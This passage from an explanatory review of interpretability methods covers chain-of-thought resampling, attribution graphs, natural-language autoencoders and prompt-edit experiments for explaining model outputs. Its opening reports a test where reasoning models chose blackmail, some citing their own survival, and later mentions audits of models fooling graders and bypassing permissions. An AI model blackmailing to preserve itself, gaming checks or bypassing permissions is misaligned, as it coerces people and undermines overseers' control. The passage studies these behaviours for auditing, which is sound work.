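The model may also treat handwritten edits as out of place and ignore them. Macar and colleagues instead chose replacement sentences from the model's own continuations, and these had much larger effects on its decisions. They also kept resampling whenever a removed idea reappeared later in the chain. They applied this method to a test scenario in which four reasoning models resorted to blackmail, sometimes after writing that their own survival came first. Those statements disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them had almost no effect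 on how often the models chose blackmail. Removing sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The statements about survival were therefore a poor explanation of the decision, although the same motive could still have influenced the models without appearing in the text.

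## Explanations drawn from the model's internal activity

A motive, or a detail such as a career break, can influence a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. To look for such influences, researchers examine activations, the lists of numbers the network computes as it processes text. Nobody can read activations directly, so every such method has to translate them into words. A reviewer then has to check whether the words describe the activity correctly and whether the activity affected the output.

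### Sparse features and their labels

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a large set of small units called neurons processes the information at each token. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, avoided working with neurons because a typical neuron seemed to do several unrelated jobs. They used sparse features instead, which come from a second network called a transcoder. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how they trained it to reproduce the neurons' output from a much larger set of units while using few of them at a time:

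training loss = Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ · (penalty for active features).

Here y is the neurons' real output at one layer, ŷ is the transcoder's approximation of it, the sum runs over the layers, and λ is the weight on the penalty. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

Training produces features without names. To label one, a researcher collects the passages where it is most active, looks at which next tokens it makes more likely, and decides what they have in common.

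Suppose a company's internal analysis of Hale's rejection contains a feature labelled "career break". The analysis explains one output, but the label is a claim about every text on which the feature fires. If the feature fires on any mention of caring for a relative, the company has misdescribed why it rejected Hale, even if it has measured the feature's effect perfectly. So an explanation of one output built from features depends on claims about the model, which a reviewer has to test on other texts.

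Ameisen and colleagues could test some labels on every possible case, because there are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99. They found many mistakes in the labels they had based on ordinary text. For example, they had taken one feature to represent sums that end in 5, but it fires when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the mistaken one fits 37 + 58. They expect worse confusion in areas such as refusals, where nobody can list all the cases.

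The corrected label was still too narrow. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the model predicted the year 1995. The journal began around 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year. When they replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

A correct label can also fail to describe what a feature does in a particular prompt. One feature that Ameisen and colleagues grouped under Michael Jordan's name responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

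### Tracing one output through the network

A list of active features doesn't reveal which of them led to the output. Ameisen and colleagues try to recover the connections with an attribution graph, which they build as follows:

1. Make a replacement model in which features stand in for the neurons. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement agreed with the original about the most likely next token on 50 percent of test prompts.
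2. Adapt the replacement to one prompt. Hold attention fixed at the pattern from the original run, and add an "error node" wherever the features fail to reproduce the neurons' output.
3. Calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
4. Prune the graph, keeping the parts with the most influence on the output. The default setting removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour explained by 20 percent.
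5. Group features with similar roles by hand, and name the groups.
6. Suppress or amplify a group in the original model, and check whether the output changes as the graph implies.

Holding attention fixed makes the calculation in step 3 simple. If a_s is the activity of an earlier feature s, and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to a later feature t on this prompt, the edge between them has the weight

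A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t).

The total input to t is the sum of its incoming edges. For example, using invented numbers, a "Texas" feature might receive 2.0 from "Dallas", 0.6 from "state" and −0.1 from an error node, for a total of 2.5. Each source's contribution to this sum is clear, because removing "Dallas" lowers the total by exactly 2.0. But the feature fires only above a threshold, and many paths can lead to one output, so the problem of backup causes arises again in the graph as a whole.

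After step 2, the adapted replacement always gives exactly the same output as the original model, because the error nodes make up any difference between them. This agreement is no evidence that the graph is right, so the evidence has to come from step 6.

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In their graph of the model's computation, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". A more direct path also links "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the middle step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found using a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the answer depended on an internal representation of the state, which the model never wrote down.

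Some of these checks are more informative than others. Lindsey and colleagues note that their procedure forces some features to respond as the graph predicts, so they put most weight on changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layer where the change had the most effect, which tests a graph only roughly. A broader comparison ranked how strongly one feature influences another, first according to the graph and then by suppressing features in the real model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72. Predictions of a change's effects were reasonably accurate one layer later but much worse over many layers.

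The method fails on some prompts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph attributed the answer to a feature that fires on tokens after "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified B as correct, because the model did so through attention, which the graph takes as given. For a garbled request to write malware, the graph consisted almost entirely of error nodes around the garbled words, so nobody could trace why the model refused. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a model may answer a question because something has suppressed its "can't answer" features. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

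### The addition example

Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one. Barez and colleagues used this example to argue against trusting a model's own account. The attribution graph shows a different method. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On another, features for a final 6 and a final 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. The paths combine to give 95. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in the conversation where the model described carrying the one, and found the same features as when the prompt contained only the addition problem.

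Interventions support the graph over the model's description. In the schoolbook method, the tens digit depends on a carry from the ones digits. But when Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for final digits, the estimate near 92 stayed mostly intact, and suppressing the rough estimates did not change the final digit. The specific effects were less consistent. Suppressing the features for a final 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9, but suppressing those for a final 9 gave 91, which doesn't fit any such rule.

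Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. The model's description fits how people add but not how this model produced 95, and on this view the mismatch needn't involve any attempt to mislead.

### Why one graph doesn't cover every prompt

The graph for the Dallas prompt supports a claim about one output. It does not show that the model answers every question of this kind by finding the state first, because several parts of the graph are specific to that prompt. The attention pattern and the error nodes come from a single run. An edge's strength also depends on how active its source feature is, so the same connection can be strong in one graph and absent from another.

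Different features may produce behaviour that looks the same from outside. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. When the model wrote a couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit", Lindsey and colleagues found features for that word active before the line began. This is good evidence that the model planned that rhyme. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder sometimes lacks a feature for the planned word.

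A more direct way to explain the model as a whole is to read the connections between features that stay the same on every prompt, which Ameisen and colleagues call global weights. Many of these are misleading because two features can be strongly connected but never active together, so the connection has no effect. Counting a connection more heavily when its features are often active together removes much of this interference, but it can also hide cases where one feature consistently prevents another from firing. The approach worked well for addition, where the researchers could restrict the analysis to features that matter for 10,000 known sums.

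The other option is to trace many prompts and count. This was impractical until recently because annotating one graph by hand takes a researcher an hour or two.

### Automated labels

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to group and label the features. It describes each feature from five passages and the tokens the feature promotes, then sorts the descriptions into named groups. The researchers applied this method to Google's Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from 2024, using 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Half the questions had a US state as the middle step and half had a country.

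The pipeline found a group of features for the middle step in 97 of the 100 graphs. The researchers checked by hand and found that it had missed the step in two of the others, and that the remaining pruned graph contained no such features. Suppressing the groups lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying them raised it. These results support a claim about the model: on questions of this form, Gemma-2-2B represents the middle step in at least 99 cases out of 100. Each graph cost about 5 cents to annotate.

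This result is stronger evidence about how often the method misses a middle step than about how often it reports one that isn't there. Every question needed a middle step, and GPT-5 mini was given the question while grouping features, so it could infer the expected step from the question. A harder test would include prompts that seem to need a middle step but that the model being explained answers from memory. The labels were also too coarse to capture the known structure of arithmetic.

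Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, measure each feature's activity on four or five related prompts, which reduces the risk of guessing its role from one. On the original prompt, one feature in the Dallas graph was most active on "is" and looked like a detector for that word. On the other prompts, it was active on whichever word came just before "capital", whether "is", "the" or "as". Its role was therefore to promote the word "capital", which nobody could have learned from the original prompt alone.

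Birardi and Paulo then tested the groups by swapping one state for another inside the network, as Lindsey and colleagues had done with Texas and California. Across 2,450 pairs of states, the model switched to the intended capital 72.8 percent of the time. The rate was 77.8 percent for book authors, 41.7 percent for company founders and 18.9 percent for painters. Random sets of features, with the same number in each layer, never exceeded 8 percent. Birardi and Paulo counted a swap as a success if any of several combinations of groups and strengths worked, but they gave the random sets a similar search over strengths, so the comparison is still informative.

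*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces neurons directly, without a transcoder. It scores the label for a group of neurons by giving it to a second language model, which predicts from the label alone which words will activate the group or which next tokens the group will promote. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real values.

| Test on capital-city questions | Labels or groups by a program | Labels or groups by people | Random groups |
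|---|---|---|---|
| Swap another state for Texas inside the model (successes out of 49) | 40 | 38 | 0 |
| Predict from the label which words activate a group (correlation) | 0.774 | 0.779 | – |
| Predict from the label which tokens a group promotes (correlation) | 0.812 | 0.648 | – |

The programs roughly matched people, but the comparisons slightly favored the programs. In the swap test, people had grouped the features for Texas only, and the program supplied the features for the other 49 states in both columns. In the prediction tests, the program wrote 20 candidate labels and kept the one with the highest score, while the expert wrote a single label. The tests also concern a question that interpretability researchers have studied many times. They show that automated labelling can save a reviewer hours of work on a familiar kind of circuit, but not how well it would work on a graph whose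 correct interpretation nobody knows.

### Turning activations into sentences

A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary sentences rather than features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds one from two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activation for one token in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, produces an estimate of the original activation from those paragraphs alone.

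If h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstruction, training tries to minimise the average squared error

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖².

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20 to 40 percent of the variance was still missing.

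The verbalizer wrote nonsense at first because it had never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and describe what a model might be thinking at the end of each one, then trained both copies on these guesses. This training gave an FVE of only 0.3 to 0.4 but taught the verbalizer to write readable text. When the researchers skipped this stage in early experiments, the text in some runs became garbled even as the FVE rose.

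Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet that ends in "rabbit", this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break before the second line, the verbalizer's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this reflected a plan, they:

1. changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description;
2. ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor;
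3. subtracted one result from the other to get a direction;
4. added a scaled version of that direction to the model's activation at the line break and let the model finish the poem.

This worked about half the time. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

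The edited description contains the word "mouse", so the change might have made that word more likely without altering a plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. The prompt offered a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting direction. Odd answers became much more common than when they added a random direction. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. But the model's tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through the public connection to the model.

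The descriptions have been most convincing as a source of leads. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the prompt mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. These examples support the explanation even if the descriptions are unreliable.

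### Invented details

The same descriptions often contain falsehoods, which researchers call confabulations. The description that correctly mentioned a rabbit also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, but the prompt contains no such line. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the verbalizer's claims about the text that Opus 4.6 was reading. In this check, 64 percent of claims about the general theme were correct, compared with 28 percent of claims about named people, places or things and 24 percent of claims about finer details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes and give little weight to any single sentence.

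These rates cover only claims about the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, notes that anyone can catch an invented quotation by checking the prompt, but that a false claim about the model's reasoning is harder to detect. Nobody knows whether the two kinds of claim are wrong equally often.

### From a good reconstruction to a true description

A high FVE may look like proof that the descriptions are true. After all, the reconstructor had nothing else to go on. Written out, the inference is:

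1. The reconstruction is close to the original activation.
2. The reconstructor got the necessary information from the description.
3. The description conveyed this information through the ordinary meaning of its words.
4. Words can convey information about an activation in this way only if what they say is true.
5. If a description as a whole is true, so is each claim in it.
6. Therefore a given claim in the description, such as that the model is planning to write "rabbit", is true.

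The reconstruction is close on average, but the 20 to 40 percent of the variance it misses could easily include an unusual detail. A model's tendency to penalize career breaks might account for very little of the total variance and still decide Hale's case.

We can safely say the information came from the description, because the reconstructor never receives the activation, and a guess made without the description would score no better than 0.

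The FVE also seems to depend heavily on the ordinary meaning of the words in the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly each time. Rewording should have destroyed any secret code the two copies had developed.

The inference fails because a description can be informative without being true. A clock that runs exactly an hour fast is always wrong, but anyone who knows about the error can work out the correct time from it. Similarly, if the verbalizer tends to name a certain chronicle whenever a passage concerns Korean history, the reconstructor can learn that the name indicates Korean history, even when the passage never mentions the chronicle.

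An experiment on the open model Qwen3.6-27B suggests that this is common. About 90 percent of the specific names, numbers and quotations in the descriptions had no support in the text. Yet swapping them for others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by only 0.072, so the false details contained much of the information. Because paraphrase and translation normally keep names and numbers, the tests for a secret code could easily have missed this.

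The clearest evidence comes from an experiment with two autoencoders trained on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller and older open model. One verbalizer started from Claude's usual guesses about each passage, while the other started from statements Claude wrote that were related to the passage but false. The researchers then trained both autoencoders for reconstruction in the same way and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether the resulting descriptions of the passages were accurate.

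| | Started from ordinary guesses | Started from false statements |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before training for reconstruction | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE afterwards | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Accurate claims before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Accurate claims afterwards | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders' final FVE scores are almost equal, although one produces about ten times as many accurate claims as the other. A reviewer therefore can't use FVE to decide which one to trust. Training for reconstruction also made the normally initialized autoencoder less accurate.

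Training did remove text that didn't help reconstruction. In another run, the researchers ended every initial description with a call for the destruction of Carthage, and the sentence disappeared within 100 of the 780 training steps. Because it was the same every time, it took up space without giving any information about a particular activation. A false statement that varies with the passage can help reconstruction, so training is less likely to remove it.

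These experiments used a small model and fewer training passages than Anthropic's version. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 was far more accurate despite a lower FVE of 0.61, so the accuracy figures probably don't apply to larger models. But the argument depends only on finding one pair of autoencoders with similar scores and very different accuracy, which these experiments did.

A description that is mostly true can still contain a false sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that, on average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The results for individual claims were too noisy for a reviewer to rely on. In the Qwen2.5-7B work, an autoencoder that started from only the last paragraph of each guess, the one about the final token, still reached an FVE of 0.67. A good score may therefore be very weak evidence for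 the other paragraphs.

Even an accurate description of an activation may not explain the output. The model could represent a rabbit at the line break but choose its rhyme through some other process. Only an intervention, such as the rabbit-to-mouse test, can provide evidence of whether the representation affects the rhyme.

### Rewarding accuracy

Good reconstruction doesn't ensure that a description is true, so one remedy is to reward truth as well. The experimenter who found the false names in the Qwen3.6-27B descriptions added a second reward, equal to the share of names and numbers in a description that also appear in the original text. If a description mentions Jake and 17 but the text contains only Jake, the reward is 0.5. Over 800 further training steps, the average share rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while the FVE barely changed, from 0.413 to 0.419. Apparently, true details could replace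 false ones without making reconstruction worse.

This improves the claims that a reader can already check against the prompt, but the reward doesn't make statements about the model's plans or suspicions more accurate. It could make those statements more misleading, because a reader who finds the names and numbers correct may trust the rest. The reward also counts exact matches, so a verbalizer can raise its score by copying words from the prompt, which the reader already has. To reward true claims about internal activity, researchers would need cases where they know what the activity represents, so the ground-truth problem remains.

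### What a reviewer can check without the weights

All these methods need the model's parameters (its weights), which is a modest obstacle for open models. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) provides a free library for making attribution graphs, and the website Neuronpedia lets people explore them without writing code. Birardi and Paulo estimate that one mid-range graphics processor can produce and group a graph in 14 to 24 minutes. Anthropic has released its autoencoder code and trained versions for several open models, so outsiders could run the experiments on Qwen that showed the weakness of the FVE.

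For a closed model such as Claude, outsiders depend on what the company publishes. They can open the interactive graphs that accompany the two 2025 papers, see how much of a graph consists of error nodes, and read the passages behind a label to judge whether it fits. They can't test a feature on new text, suppress it, or find out how many other prompts gave an unreadable graph. They could trace an open model instead, but that would explain the open model rather than Claude.

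A reviewer can check every quotation, name and number in a natural-language description of the model's internal activity against the prompt, if they have it. Many errors are a good reason to distrust the description, but finding none supports only its claims about the prompt. If the company also publishes descriptions for neighbouring tokens, the reviewer can see which claims recur.

The remaining check is to rerun the model on a changed prompt, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with "vodka" and "champagne". This doesn't require the weights. Whether internal evidence helps people predict the results of such edits is a separate question. Suppose the company shows Hale a graph in which a "career break" feature leads to "reject". Rerunning the model with the break deleted from the application could support the claim that the break mattered, but couldn't show that this feature was responsible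 or that its label was right.

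## Prompt edits as a test of what caused an output

Researchers have automated rerunning models on edited prompts and have done this for thousands of outputs. They have also used the results to test whether tools that read a model's activations help predict what an edit will do.

### Measuring the effect of an edit

Let p(x) be the probability that the model shows some behaviour on prompt x, such as answering "reject" or making a particular mistake. If x′ is the edited prompt, the effect of the edit is

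effect = p(x′) − p(x).

A reviewer usually has to estimate both probabilities by running each prompt many times and counting.

In the randomNum case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses, and in only 1 of 30 after Karvonen and colleagues' automated investigator renamed the parameters max and min to a and b. The estimated effect is

1/30 − 26/30 = −0.83,

a fall of 83 percentage points. Its standard error is

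√(0.867 × 0.133/30 + 0.033 × 0.967/30) ≈ 0.07,

and doubling this gives a margin of about 14 points either way. That margin is only rough, because the formula works badly for rates close to 0 or 1. Newcombe's method, which handles such rates better, puts the fall between 62 and 92 points. Chance can't explain a change of this size, though 30 responses are too few to detect small effects reliably.

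The investigator also tried other edits:

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the mistake |
|---|---|
| Original, with max and min | 87% |
| Parameters named a and b | 3% |
| Parameters named multiplier and offset | 10% |
| Only max renamed (a and min) | 17% |
| Only min renamed (max and offset) | 7% |
| Parameters named upper and lower | 57% |
| Parameters named range and offset | 20% |
| Function shown without the rest of the program | 93% |
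| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
| Request to look for bugs added | 43% |

Renaming either parameter removes most of the mistakes, so the error depends on both names together. Other names that suggest limits, such as upper and lower, also cause it fairly often. The rest of the program seems to make little difference.

The last two rows are harder to interpret. The comment lowered the rate by 13 points, but the margin of error is about 20, so it may not have helped. The request to look for bugs halved the rate. Because the mistake often persisted anyway, the investigator's written report lists as refuted the idea that Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug to seem helpful, but the experiment doesn't clearly support that conclusion. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, and they use only the measured effects as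 ground truth.

### Automating the investigation

The system that found and investigated this mistake is called CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It works in four steps:

1. Sample. Run the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Screen. Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and pick out surprising behaviours that occur at least 30 percent of the time. For each one, Opus writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour.
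3. Investigate. Have an Opus agent propose causes and test them with about 10 to 15 edits. The model under study writes 30 new responses for each edit, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the yes-or-no question for every response.
4. Verify. Have a judge score how well the experiments support the explanation, and keep the investigation if it scores at least 8 out of 10.

The question stays the same throughout, so the agent can't redefine the behaviour after seeing the results. But the judge is a separate run of Opus and may overlook the same things as the investigator.

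Very small details in a prompt can change the output. In one case, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story stayed a comedy when the phrase was "I love being accepted". In another case, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14, and all 30 responses picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list. The model's chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason, but when the show was moved to the end of the list, only 4 responses picked it.

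Karvonen and colleagues turned each investigation into as many as four claims, each stating that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The gap between these thresholds makes mislabelling by chance less likely. Suppose an edit has no effect on a behaviour that occurs half the time. With 30 responses to each prompt, a change of 50 points would appear about once in 7,000 edits. With 10 responses, which the researchers used for cheaper training data, it would appear about once in 24. The "false" labels are less reliable, even with 30 responses. An edit that really lowers a rate from 65 to 35 percent would show a change of 15 points or less about one time in nine.

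For Gemma-3-27B, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims. The researchers kept those for which a judge found a concrete mechanism and balanced the true and false ones, which left 1,637. They then removed claims whose results another agent couldn't reproduce and claims whose edits changed several things at once, which left 1,294. This final set over-represents behaviours with a clear cause, so the researchers also repeated their main tests on all 4,433 claims.

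An investigation cost about $1.90 in fees for the Claude models, or $0.90 in the cheaper version, so an auditor could afford hundreds of them. These figures exclude the cost of running the model under study.

### When an edit is a poor test

Renaming two parameters changes nothing else in a program, but editing ordinary prose can change more than intended. If a reviewer asks a language model to rewrite Hale's letter without the career break, the new letter may also have better spelling and a more confident tone. Any of these changes could affect the answer.

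In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed how badly this kind of test can mislead. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite them to begin with a consonant. They then scored the reviews with a reward model, a program whose scores developers use to train other models. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, although they had told it to change nothing else. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, so the reward model appeared to score reviews lower for beginning with a vowel.

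Their remedy is to rewrite the text a second time to put the feature back. When GPT-4o restored the opening vowel, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6. If R is the score and Re(y, w) is a rewrite of text y that has the feature (w = 1) or lacks it (w = 0), they replace the comparison

R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

with

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).

GPT-4o has polished both texts, so the effects of its polishing should cancel out. As the researchers added more typos, the estimated effect of an opening vowel stayed near zero, while the simpler comparison became more misleading.

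The proof that this works assumes that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unwanted change in both directions, and that the effects of those changes simply add to the feature's own effect. The second assumption may fail for a decision like Lind's, where fixing one shortcoming helps only if the other is fixed too. Reber and colleagues tested the method on reward models and a sentiment classifier, not on chatbots. The method measures an average effect over many texts. For a single applicant, it would compare two polished letters, neither of which the applicant sent.

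Some behaviours are so unstable that almost any edit changes them. A model may call a story's main character Sarah, then switch to Anna after a trivial rewording. Collecting more responses doesn't solve this, because the variation comes from the wording of the prompt rather than from sampling. CHIVE's reproducibility check helps, since a second agent remakes the edit from a description of its purpose. About 90 percent of the claims passed this check. A reviewer working by hand can try several wordings of the same edit, along with some edits that shouldn't matter.

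An edited prompt can also look unnatural. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), a language model edited job, loan and university applications. One edited application gave a loan applicant named Miguel Garcia a Hindu religious affiliation. A model might respond to the unusual combination rather than to religion itself.

For some questions, a natural edit may be almost impossible to write. If investigators suspect that a model behaved well only because it recognised a safety test, they would need a version of the scenario that looks real. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum post about CHIVE, points out how hard this would be when the scenario gives the model an opportunity to kill someone.

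Even a clean edit may identify only part of a cause. A user asked Qwen3-8B for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was the world's first fascist dictator, and 29 of 30 responses described a peace-seeking Wilson. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, only 3 of 30 described a peace-seeking leader. Wilson's name triggered the behaviour because of what the model had learned about him in training, which no prompt edit can remove.

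### From one prompt to many

The randomNum experiments explain a mistake on one prompt, but some also suggest how Gemma would behave on others. Because the mistake survives without the rest of the program and when the names are upper and lower, Gemma would probably make it in other programs that contain this function. The experiments don't show whether it misreads other functions in the same way. In another investigation, a model replaced a user's data with a sine wave while converting code to MATLAB, a programming language. When the agent tried more prompts, it saw sine waves in other MATLAB requests but never with R or JavaScript. This supports a model-level claim about MATLAB requests but doesn't give a reliable rate, because the agent chose the prompts itself.

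To estimate a rate, investigators can make the same kind of edit to a large sample of prompts. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model read 30 applications and suggest factors that might affect decisions. For each factor, a model then wrote two versions of each of up to 2,500 applications, one with more of the factor and one with less. The effect is the difference between the two versions' acceptance rates. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from a minority religion than for those from a majority one.

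They tested such differences with McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs where the two versions got different answers. In the invented hiring example, deleting the career break changed 6 rejections to "advance" and no "advance" to a rejection. If career breaks made no difference on average, a change would be as likely to go either way, and all six would go the same way with probability

2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03.

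This is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But auditors who test 30 irrelevant factors should expect one or two to pass that threshold by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of factors. With 30 factors, the threshold becomes 0.0017, so the career break no longer passes.

This limits what auditors can say about career breaks in general, but doesn't affect the explanation of Hale's own rejection. Arcuschin and colleagues have the reverse problem, because they ran each version of an application only once. Their average effects are well supported, but a different answer for one applicant might be due to chance.

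The method also depends on good edits and good suggested factors. A quality check removed 42 percent of the candidate factors because their edits changed other things too, and the method misses any factor that the language model never suggested. When the researchers secretly instructed Gemma-3-27B to favour or penalise particular factors, the method detected 34 of the 40 biases.

### Whether activation-reading tools help predict an edit's effect

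If an explanation identifies what caused an output, it should help someone predict which prompt edits will change that output. Karvonen and colleagues used their claims to test three tools that translate activations into words. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original prompt and response along with one claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition it had no other information. In each of the other conditions it could also use one of the tools up to five times. The tools were a natural-language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder (which lists the active features with a label for each) and an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about another model's activations).

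The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They also repeated the test with predictors from two other companies:

| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
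| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's much worse. The researchers then looked for conditions in which the tools would help and found none. They varied the number of tool calls and the number of tokens per call. They had another model, Claude Fable 5, work overnight on improving the instructions for each tool. They also replaced Gemma-3-27B with Qwen3-8B, both with and without a chain of thought, and tried the full, unfiltered set of claims.

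The predictor did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt required replies in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned that MiniLM can't generate text, so the predictor lowered its estimate of the probability that the claim was true from 0.50 to 0.25, and the claim was false.

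In another case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled the predictor. Gemma had entered the channel name "xqc" in a request for information about a streaming service, copying a default value from an unrelated tool in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. With them, the predictor's estimate that changing the default would matter fell from 0.56 to 0.32, although changing it eliminated the behaviour.

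Overall, the autoencoder made the predictor more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. The predictor's accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent on false claims but fell from 73 to 63 percent on true claims.

The tools' output usually described both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but almost never linked them as cause and effect. A judge checked the descriptions for 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, and found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3. Vaguer hints appeared for 47 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones, but added almost nothing to what the predictor could already work out from the prompt and response.

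Activations can still help predict other things. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tested an activation oracle on 489 questions about responses that a Qwen model had not yet written, such as how it would begin or which example it would give. The oracle got 71 percent right, while another company's model, GLM-5.3, got 48 percent from the prompt alone. The oracle's training included predicting behaviour, which may have helped. These questions were about what the model would do on a given prompt, whereas CHIVE's claims are about what would make it do something else.

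### How far the negative result extends

Karvonen and colleagues work with Anthropic, which regularly uses such tools to examine its new models. They conclude that causal claims based on the tools' output are only suggestive evidence until the tools do better on tests like this one. They also give several reasons to interpret the result cautiously.

Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. Anthropic's audits often concern more sophisticated behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader, and a model may represent those more distinctly. But there is little reason to trust a tool on harder behaviours if it doesn't help with simple ones.

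The researchers let the predictor read activations but not change them or the prompt, because either change would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. So the result isn't evidence against interventions such as replacing the Texas features with California ones. It also doesn't show how well any predictor could do, since some effects may be impossible to foresee.

Auditors often ask what the model believed, such as whether it thought bypassing a permission was legitimate. An accurate answer could be valuable even if it doesn't help predict the effect of an edit. But the researchers point out that such an answer usually implies that the belief affected what the model did. Learning that the model thought the bypass was legitimate is reassuring only if it wouldn't have bypassed the permission otherwise.

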